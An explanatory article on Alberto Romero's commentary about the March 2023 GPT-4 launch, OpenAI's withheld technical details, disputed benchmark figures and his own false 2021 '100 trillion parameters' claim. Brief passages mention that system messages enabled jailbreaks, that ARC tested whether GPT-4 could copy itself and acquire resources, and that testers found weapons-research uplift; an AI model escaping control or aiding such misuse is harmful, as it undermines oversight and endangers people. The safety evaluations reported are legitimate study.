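# Alberto Romero on the GPT-4 launch and OpenAI's undisclosed technical details

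## What OpenAI launched in March 2023 and what Romero made of it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI published GPT-4's test scores and a long account of its risks, but did not disclose its size, design or the make-up of its training data. Alberto Romero was one of the writers who covered the launch and objected to the lack of disclosure. He writes The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, and describes himself as "a writer who once tried to be an engineer".

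Romero started the newsletter on Substack in June 2022, after a year and a half on Medium. He brought 700 email addresses with him, and according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Year One* he had almost 13,000 subscribers a year later. He takes no advertising or sponsorship and lives off subscriptions, which is why much of his writing on GPT-4 is behind a paywall. KDnuggets' *Alberto Romero* also lists him as an analyst at the firm CambrianAI, specialising in language models. Looking back on his first year, he called his position "anti-hype", though in a September 2021 article he had helped spread the false claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters.

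A parameter is a number inside a neural network that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by its parameter count. Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token through only some of the parameters, so the model can be very large yet do comparatively little arithmetic per token. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input, in GPT-4's case text and images.

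### The launch

The German outlet Heise reported that on 9 March Andreas Braun, chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, told an audience that GPT-4 would arrive the following week along with multimodal models, and gave video as an example. The day before the launch, Romero (2023) was doubtful in *What You May Have Missed #21* because the announcement came from Microsoft's German branch, concerned a model that belonged to OpenAI, and preceded any official release. He did think a multimodal GPT-4 would be "a key milestone for the field". GPT-4 arrived when Braun had said it would, but it accepted only images, not video, in addition to text.

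OpenAI launched GPT-4 on a Tuesday in March 2023, the same day that Google and Anthropic released rival models to developers, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. OpenAI published a research post, a product post and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which a critic quoted in Fortune (2023) said was 98 pages long. The report describes what GPT-4 could do in detail but gives very little information on how OpenAI made it. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard network design for language models. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token in public and licensed text, then adjusted it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI withheld further technical details, citing competition and safety.

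### *GPT-4 in 10 Keys*

A day after the launch, Romero (2023) published *GPT-4 in 10 Keys*, a "succinct overview" of the model that included its disappointments. He took most of his citations from OpenAI's three documents, so the essay was a guide to the company's claims and could hardly test them independently. The free part contains only an introduction and a list of headings that breaks off partway through the seventh, "Limitation…". The rest is for paying subscribers, and no full copy appears to be freely available. The headings still show what he thought worth putting first, and readers can check each one against OpenAI's figures.

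Romero opened with image input, and called GPT-4 "the first good multimodal large language model". OpenAI demonstrated the feature with an example in which GPT-4 explains a joke photograph of a bulky, outdated monitor plug sticking out of a modern phone's charging port. The exam results are a better guide, because OpenAI ran the tests with and without images. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, images raised GPT-4's score from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th. On most exams they made little or no difference, and on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored lower with images (30 of 150) than without (36). Hardly anyone could try image input, which OpenAI said in its launch post was a research preview it was preparing with a single partner.

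OpenAI gave subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of its chatbot, immediate access to GPT-4, with a cap on use. Developers had to join a waiting list for the API, which lets other software use the model. OpenAI charged them 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of answer. The standard version had a context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once) of 8,192 tokens. A second version, with more limited access, had a window of 32,768 tokens, or about 50 pages, at twice the price. A prompt that nearly filled this longer window cost almost two dollars, not counting the answer. OpenAI said it was still improving the model's quality on long texts.

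Romero's fourth heading, "High performance on human exams and language/vision benchmarks", covered the part of the launch that spread most widely. The figures below come from OpenAI's report. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, and GSM-8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
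|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213, about 10th percentile | 298, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4, about 54th percentile | 4, about 54th percentile |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 260, below 5th percentile | 392, below 5th percentile |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
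| GSM-8K | 57.1% | 92.0% |

GPT-4's gains are large but uneven. It did no better than its predecessor on GRE Writing or on two advanced school exams in English, and it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The MMLU result is the most solid of the headline numbers, since the best rival had reached 75.2% even with tuning for the benchmark. When OpenAI translated the questions, GPT-4 did better in 24 of 26 languages than earlier models had done in English. The HumanEval score looks less impressive beside the 65.8% that other researchers had already got from GPT-3.5 with a method called CodeT. The GSM-8K score should count for less because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data.

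Such leakage is a concern for every test of this kind, because a model trained on the questions may only be repeating memorized answers. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. It also tested GPT-4 on a version of each exam with those questions removed, and reported the lower of the two scores.

All of these numbers are now out of date. As of late 2026, leading models complete programming jobs that would take an expert a day or more, and many far harder tests are no longer difficult for them.

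### The bar exam percentile

Fortune (2023) repeated on launch day that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%. The percentile ranking has held up badly. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for its source. The body that writes the Uniform Bar Exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain how this one was derived, although it does for most of the other exams. The closest thing to an explanation was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the test for OpenAI, which referred to a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration".

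That chart was for the February 2019 Illinois exam. Most people who take the bar in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Among July candidates, GPT-4's score would be at about the 68th percentile. Martínez then modelled the scores of first-time takers and estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among them. Among those who passed, he estimated that it was at about the 48th percentile overall (his table gives 45th) and the 15th on the essays.

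He also tested the score itself. He reproduced the 158 multiple-choice points but questioned how the original team had graded the essays, which made up the other 140.

Two members of that team, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, rejected the criticism when a first version of it appeared. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the 90th percentile was if anything conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, when law students may have learned more. Neither reason answers the main objection, which is that February candidates are a weak comparison group in any year because so many of them failed in July. The improvement over GPT-3.5 holds whichever chart one uses, and Martínez himself calls it an impressive leap, but the public never saw the qualification that "better than nine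 in ten candidates" needed.

### Predicting GPT-4 before it existed

The fifth key was "Predictive scaling: what will future models be capable of?" A very large training run is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to use small runs to predict how the large one would turn out.

The basis is a scaling law, a measured regularity that links a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method, the largest of them with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured each model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next token badly, on a body of internal program code that it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted a curve to the results:

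$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $L$ is the loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the small models. Because $b$ is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since text is never fully predictable. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

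Loss means little to users, so OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, this time from models with up to a thousandth of the compute. It assumed that the average of the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of compute, $\alpha C^{-k}$. If $k$ were, hypothetically, 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve that average. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the published graph shows, and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

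This is a real result, but it is narrower than Romero's question. Researchers who know the loss in advance still can't tell which exams a model will pass, and OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to forecast. One example was a task called hindsight neglect, on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders also couldn't use the curves to make their own forecasts, because the horizontal axis of both graphs gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the actual amount appears nowhere.

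### Steerability and limitations

Romero's sixth key, "improved steerability", referred to a feature that let developers set the model's tone and task in a separate instruction, the system message. OpenAI admitted in the launch post that system messages were also the easiest way to "jailbreak" GPT-4, or get around its restrictions. The technical report includes a broader test of whether the model did what people wanted. Human judges who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts.

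The openly available text of the essay stops at GPT-4's limitations, about which OpenAI was fairly frank. GPT-4 still "hallucinated", stating falsehoods as facts. It had little information about events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience. On OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, which the company designed to provoke errors, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5. The launch post gives what seems to be the same result as "40% higher". The two figures agree if GPT-3.5 scored a little under 50%, in which case GPT-4 still got about a third of the answers wrong.

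GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content, and it followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. On a standard set of provocative prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. As part of the safety training, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself grade answers against a written rubric and used the grades as an extra reward. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

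The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-4 both amazing and a failure in a reaction that Communications of the ACM republished. He accepted the exam scores but held that the core problems of truthfulness and reliability were unchanged from a year earlier. OpenAI's own numbers are compatible with that if a problem counts as solved only when it is eliminated. A later survey of the series, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), treats the launch as a model of openness because OpenAI published benchmark results, safety findings and admitted weaknesses together. That is fair regarding GPT-4's behaviour, but it does not apply to how the model was built, which is what Romero wanted to know.

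### *GPT-4: The Bitterer Lesson*

Later in March Romero published a second essay on the model, *GPT-4: The Bitterer Lesson*. The title plays on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The blog post *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* quotes Sutton's claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems and keep losing to those who simply use more computing power. Readers of Romero's essay took him to be arguing further that people have contributed little to the best AI systems, and contribute less with each new GPT.

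He set out the underlying view at length two years later in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3*, on a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. His position there is more careful than the slogan. He writes that better algorithms help, but that whoever can choose should add computing power first, because money reliably buys it, while clever ideas arrive unpredictably. He is not quite consistent about the lesson's status, calling it "an empirical observation" early in the essay and "a fundamental truth" a little further on.

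GPT-4 offers him some support. OpenAI found that the model's exam ability came mostly from the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text on a huge scale. On multiple-choice questions, the model did equally well on average before and after human feedback. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the raw GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and it improved greatly only after people had judged its answers. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that Sutton was writing about researchers' knowledge, and that language models still depend on good data, which only people can supply. On that view, the human contribution has moved from the design to the training data.

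In March 2023, no one outside OpenAI could work out how much of GPT-4's advance came from scale and how much from design. Doing so would have required the parameter count, the training compute and a description of the data, none of which OpenAI had published.

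## OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy and Romero's objection

Near the start of the technical report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for withholding details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". Kahn (2023), who interviewed several of the model's builders, reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* that OpenAI also withheld the number of chips and the carbon footprint.

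OpenAI was more forthcoming about safety training. It described how it had filtered erotic text out of the training data and trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. It also published part of the rubric GPT-4 used to grade refusals. OpenAI disclosed these details even though they might be useful to someone trying to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would only advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name them or set a date. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had already tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources unaided, and found early versions ineffective at it. But ARC could not train the model further and never had the version that OpenAI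 released. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both further training and the released version.

People on all sides of the dispute used the word "open" for four different things. The first is open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The second is a published method, described well enough for another well-funded laboratory to repeat the work. The third is disclosure of basic facts, such as the parameter count and a general account of the data, which would fill a page. The fourth is access for auditors, which lets chosen outsiders examine a model while the public learns nothing. A company can grant any of these without the others. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) draws part of the distinction, calling a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses its practices.

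### Competition first, safety later

The day after the launch, Vincent put the complaints to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in an interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Sutskever called both reasons, competition and safety, "self evident" but gave competition more weight. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", he said, but would become so as models grew more powerful. He ranked the reasons the same way for Kahn. By his account, then, the safety reason was mostly about later models.

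When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it makes no sense to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, if it is going to be extremely potent. That argument applies to releasing weights, and perhaps methods, but hardly to publishing a parameter count.

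OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could save hours of research into unconventional weapons compared with a search engine, and one of them connected it to other software to find purchasable substitutes for a drug. Both kinds of misuse required access to the model, which OpenAI was now selling, but not knowledge of its parameter count, training compute or hardware. Those details matter to somebody who wants to build a similar model and has the thousands of chips and great deal of money it requires, which in 2023 meant a rival company or a state.

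Safety is a reasonable ground for withholding the training method but a weak one for withholding the model's size. A better method lowers the cost of a capable model for everyone, falling chip prices lower it further, and nobody can recall the method once it is public. An efficient architecture carries some of the same risk. The dataset falls in between. Exact instructions for assembling it amount to part of the method, while a general account of its sources and languages would help critics more than attackers.

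OpenAI gave a better version of this argument in its technical report. The company was worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that laboratories racing each other would let safety standards slip. On that view even publishing a parameter count could do harm, since rivals could use it to decide how much to spend, so competition and safety become a single reason for secrecy. OpenAI had recruited forecasters with good track records to study the problem, and they predicted that a quieter launch and a further six months' delay would both reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it launched without the further delay. It is hard to believe that OpenAI kept the parameter count secret mainly to slow the race when it would not delay the launch for that purpose.

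Keeping GPT-4's size secret did not fully protect OpenAI from competitors. In the week of the launch, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small model made by training Meta's LLaMA on answers from an older OpenAI model, at a cost of about $600. Clark reports in *Import AI 321* that in a blind comparison Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. The researchers needed only the older model's outputs, not its specifications. The only competitors OpenAI could hope to hold off through secrecy were the few firms able to train a model like GPT-4 from scratch.

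### *How OpenAI Fooled Us All*

Romero made his case in *How OpenAI Fooled Us All*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge. It must date from 2023, after 15 March, because he quotes the Verge interview of that day and refers to a post of 24 February "this year". He begins with a parody in which OpenAI announces that its GPT-7 is an AGI but declines to explain how it works or let anyone check. He admits that the sarcasm may be excessive, but the argument beneath it is fairly orderly.

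Romero concedes that "no one would dispute a private company's decision to choose profits" and that a company may turn into something that looks nothing like its original promise. But he accuses OpenAI of hypocrisy for dropping its commitments while keeping the "moral high ground". OpenAI introduced itself in 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which Romero thinks was the main reason it attracted so many supporters. Since then it had gone from open-source to closed-source, from non-profit to for-profit and from independence to being "fully corporate". Yet in the post of 24 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, was still describing a mission to benefit all of humanity.

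Romero's concession about profit makes his argument hard to answer on business grounds, because OpenAI would face the same charge even if it showed that secrecy was prudent. The concession also narrows the argument, which wouldn't apply to a company that kept the same secrets but had never promised anything. The weakest step is the one from broken commitments to hypocrisy. Openness is only one means of benefiting humanity, so OpenAI could change its mind about openness without lying about its goal. Romero therefore needs evidence that OpenAI became secretive for its own advantage, and Sutskever provided it by putting competition first.

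Romero's charge that OpenAI had become corporate, closed-source and for-profit was not new. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be* (2023) made the same three criticisms in its full headline, and readers were already discussing it on 28 February, two weeks before the launch. In March, Romero could also cite the technical report and the interview.

Romero also wrote, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #22*, that researchers "can't truly study" models independently without weights or code. He was talking about Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM, but the objection also applies to GPT-4, and it holds regardless of what anyone had promised. Meeting it would require disclosing much more than a parameter count. Outsiders with ordinary access can test how a model behaves, as Martínez did when he reproduced part of the bar exam result, but they cannot examine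 its internals or find out whether the test questions were in its training data.

### What OpenAI had actually promised

Romero writes that OpenAI's "original charter is dead", but the text he quotes is the founding post of 2015. The Charter is a separate document, which Clark (2018) called recently published when testifying for OpenAI before a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Packt Hub quoted this clause when the Charter was new, so readers could have known about five years before the GPT-4 launch that OpenAI expected to publish less.

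The founding post is also weaker evidence than Romero suggests. The paragraph he quotes is about money and doesn't mention publishing. In a later passage, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI says researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", which falls short of a pledge to publish everything.

A year after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI (2024) responded to a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a co-founder, by releasing an email that Sutskever had sent him in January 2016, within weeks of the company's founding. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". The longer text published by Internal Tech Emails includes a safety argument. If AI improved itself very suddenly, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything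 would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI.

Romero would have to answer that OpenAI still reversed itself, as Sutskever's "we were wrong" seems to admit. The documents support him on the most important point, because the Charter gives safety and security as grounds for publishing less, but not competition, which Sutskever put first. On an early mission page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI also wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". In the same sentence it said it expected to create formal processes for withholding some things, so it ruled out only secrecy for gain. Romero does not quote that line, which would have supported his objection better than the one he chose.

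OpenAI's tax returns suggest the same thing. US non-profits must describe their mission in these returns every year, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. In 2018, OpenAI dropped its wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities". It kept the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" through the 2023 return, which covers the year it gave competition as its main reason for secrecy.

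The 2016 email helps OpenAI less than the company hoped. OpenAI's post used an ellipsis in place of Sutskever's statement that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat reported. That is close to Romero's own premise that openness won OpenAI its supporters. But it complicates his story of a company that started out sincere and went bad, because at least two of the founders expected from the start to share less later, although the reason for doing so had changed by 2023.

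### What the secrecy cost other people

Other critics were less concerned with OpenAI's character than with the information it withheld. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Ben Schmidt (2023), a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, argued that training data shapes what a model writes, and that nobody can decide where a model should not be used without knowing what went into it. He gave the example of GPT-2, for which OpenAI had picked web pages by their votes on Reddit. OpenAI then used that collection as a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. Because this was public, others could rebuild the collection and look through it, and Schmidt says it was easy to find awful material there. OpenAI did not disclose enough about GPT-4's training data for them to do the same.

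His argument is a stronger case for disclosure than Romero's. It would apply even to a company that had never promised anything, and a general description of the data would partly satisfy it. But people cannot tell from the data how the model behaves after human feedback has reshaped it, so disclosure could only supplement testing.

William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had every right to stop rivals copying its models. He objected to the company "masquerading as research" with a paper of more than 90 pages whose benchmark scores no reader could reproduce. He said Google also kept models private but wrote papers that others could in principle follow. He expected younger companies to take OpenAI's example as permission. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, complained in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source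 and Shrouded in Secrecy* that OpenAI had also not reported the emissions or the hours of human labour behind the model.

Several people suspected a third reason, which was that disclosing the training data could expose OpenAI to lawsuits. Getty Images had sued Stability AI in January 2023 for training an image generator on its photographs. The generator's training data was public, so people could look for their own work in it. "Openness makes you vulnerable", the intellectual property scholar Andres Guadamuz said in Fast Company's *Critics denounce a lack of transparency around GPT-4’s tech*. Schmidt made the same point in his thread. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever said that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. This does not prove a legal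 motive, but such a motive would explain why OpenAI withheld even a general description of the data, which safety does not explain well.

Few people defended OpenAI's secrecy outright. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, came closest. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons but that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions, and she wanted independent third parties to have a larger role in judging risks and releases. Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that wider study of models would help people develop safeguards, and OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that reason. Whittlestone's position seems the most sensible of those offered in 2023, since publishing a method can be dangerous but the company shouldn't decide alone what counts as dangerous.

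### Openness after GPT-4

Sutskever had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. On 31 January 2025, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was drawing attention for a strong open model, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would release some weights and publish some research, according to Vice. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", as reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority. Critics of the GPT-4 launch can fairly cite this reply, but Altman was not asked about GPT-4's specifications and did not mention them.

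In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two mixture-of-experts models that it called its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes much of the kind of information about these models that OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
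| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |

OpenAI could not have hidden some of this, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. But it chose to reveal that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. It said little about the data beyond "trillions of tokens" with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI also focused its safety work for the release where the item-by-item test suggests it should. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, to see what an attacker might do with the weights, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk.

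OpenAI has become less open about its leading commercial models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. OpenAI lost 14 points. Among the six companies covered in every edition, it fell from second place in 2023 to second from last. Part of the fall reflects stricter criteria. But OpenAI scored nothing for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Amazon and Google also scored nothing in that category, so Falcon's worry about precedent was reasonable, although the index cannot show that they were following OpenAI. IBM scored 95 overall, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything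 on the list and stay in business.

OpenAI has since revised the texts that critics had cited against it. In its tax return for 2024, it cut the mission statement to one sentence, dropping the line about financial return and the word "safely". Fortune (2026) reports that "safely" had been in every earlier return, but Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in 2022. In 2026 the company issued new principles that omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, as the commentary *Their principles* points out. OpenAI had quoted that promise in the GPT-4 report's discussion of racing.

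Lawmakers have begun to take some of these choices away from companies. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation, including the parameter count and training compute, and give it to regulators on request. This is roughly what Whittlestone wanted, and it partly addresses Schmidt's complaint about data. The American state laws focus more on how developers manage risk. According to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and New York will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting. Neither duty would have revealed GPT-4's size. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*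 that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, five years after OpenAI declared its commitment to independent auditing.

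## The 2021 article that said GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters

Romero published a false figure for GPT-4's size eighteen months before he criticised OpenAI for hiding the size. He got the number from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, a Californian company that makes an AI chip from an entire silicon wafer. *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (Knight, 2021), published in Wired that August, quoted Feldman: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." Feldman added that the model would not be ready for several years.

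Romero later recalled that as soon as he read this he "knew it was a banger". In September he published a Medium article headlined *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters*, followed by "500x the Size of GPT-3". By his own count it drew 100,000 views, mostly from Google searches, and at first it was the only source for the claim apart from Wired.

Romero went back over the wording in his apology, *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*. Feldman had said "about" 100 trillion, and the headline dropped the "about". The article quoted Feldman in full, but Romero then wrote that GPT-4 would come out in "a few years", where Feldman had said "several". He now thinks Feldman may have had a later model in mind, because by the time of the apology people expected GPT-4 within about a year and a half of his article. The headline also left out that the figure was second-hand, an omission the apology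 doesn't mention. Other writers went further. Analytics Insight wrote that, "according to reports", the model "is trained on" 100 trillion parameters, as if OpenAI had already built it.

### The warning sign Romero missed

Romero's apology lists two details that should have made him cautious, the "about" and the "several years". A more important one, in the first lines of the Wired article, was that Feldman was announcing hardware that could run models of up to 120 trillion parameters, when the largest in existence had about a trillion. Feldman admitted to Knight that nobody had yet made a model of that size and that Cerebras had tested its system with "synthetic parameters". His company stood to gain if people believed that the best-known AI laboratory would soon need such a machine. He didn't necessarily invent the figure, and may have misunderstood a conversation about OpenAI's distant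 ambitions. But he was an interested party describing another company's plans, and Romero admits taking his statement at face value.

The roundness of the number was another reason for doubt. In an interview with VentureBeat about the same announcement, Feldman said that the human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and called his hardware "brain-scale". The podcaster Lex Fridman had made the same comparison a year earlier in a video, *GPT-3 vs Human Brain* (Fridman, 2020). He asked what it would cost to train a language model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and called this imaginary model "GPT-4HB". So the number was linked to the name GPT-4 before Feldman spoke to Wired, though only as a thought experiment.

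### Why the figure looked less absurd in 2021

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a model with 100 trillion would be about 571 times as large. GPT-3 was itself more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and Feldman told VentureBeat that models had grown a thousandfold in two years. Whether anyone could afford to train a model with 100 trillion parameters depended on how much text it would need, and the accepted estimate of that changed between Romero's article and his correction.

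The following calculation is an illustration and not Romero's own. A common approximation for the training compute $C$ of a dense model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, the formula gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is almost exactly the figure OpenAI published.

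In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that as the compute budget $C$ grows, the ideal model size $N$ grows roughly as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves data to grow only as $C^{0.27}$. Data should therefore grow as $N^{0.27/0.73}$, or about $N^{0.37}$. A model 571 times the size of GPT-3 would then need only about ten times as much text, or some 3 trillion tokens.

In the spring of 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overturned this result. Its researchers concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and took a similar amount of compute to train, but it was clearly better. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Kaplan's team had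 varied the amount of data, so Romero overstated the case when he explained the change by saying they had not factored it in. DeepMind said Kaplan's team had not adjusted the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training changes the parameters, to the length of each run, and this made additional data look less useful than it was.

By the 20-token rule, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens, over 1,400 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. The table compares the results with GPT-4's training compute, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The costs scale up the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 that Fridman used in *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*. He assumed that cost is proportional to the number of parameters, which amounts to keeping the amount of training data fixed.

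| Assumption about data | Tokens | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data as GPT-3 (Fridman) | 0.3 trillion | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ | about 9 | $2.6 billion |
| 2020 scaling law | 3.1 trillion | $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ | about 90 | $27 billion |
| 2022 Chinchilla rule | 2,000 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ | about 57,000 | $17.5 trillion |

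Fridman also assumed that training would become twice as efficient every 16 months, which lowered his own estimate to $325 million by 2024. The same efficiency gain would lower the cost under the 2020 law to about $3.4 billion, which was far-fetched but conceivable for a company with rich backers and "several years" to wait. Under the Chinchilla rule, the cost would still be over $2 trillion. These estimates all assume a dense model. A mixture of experts with 100 trillion parameters could have cost much less.

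So Romero's mistake in 2021 was in his sourcing. The number did not contradict what researchers then believed about scale, and a careful writer could have reported it as a chip-maker's claim. By the spring of 2022, 100 trillion parameters was close to impossible for a dense model trained the way DeepMind recommended. Size was also becoming less necessary. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* reports that the company MosaicML said it could train a model of GPT-3's quality for under $500,000, about a ninth of the figure Fridman had used.

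### Altman's denial and Romero's seven months of silence

Altman contradicted Feldman almost at once, when someone asked him about the Wired quotation at an online meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a report based on an attendee's notes, Altman said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that with GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to use much more compute than GPT-3 but not to be much larger. About 250 people attended, and nobody recorded the session. The notes were removed from the forum LessWrong because Altman wanted the exchange to stay more or less off the record. Another attendee complained that the notes had left out many of his hedges.

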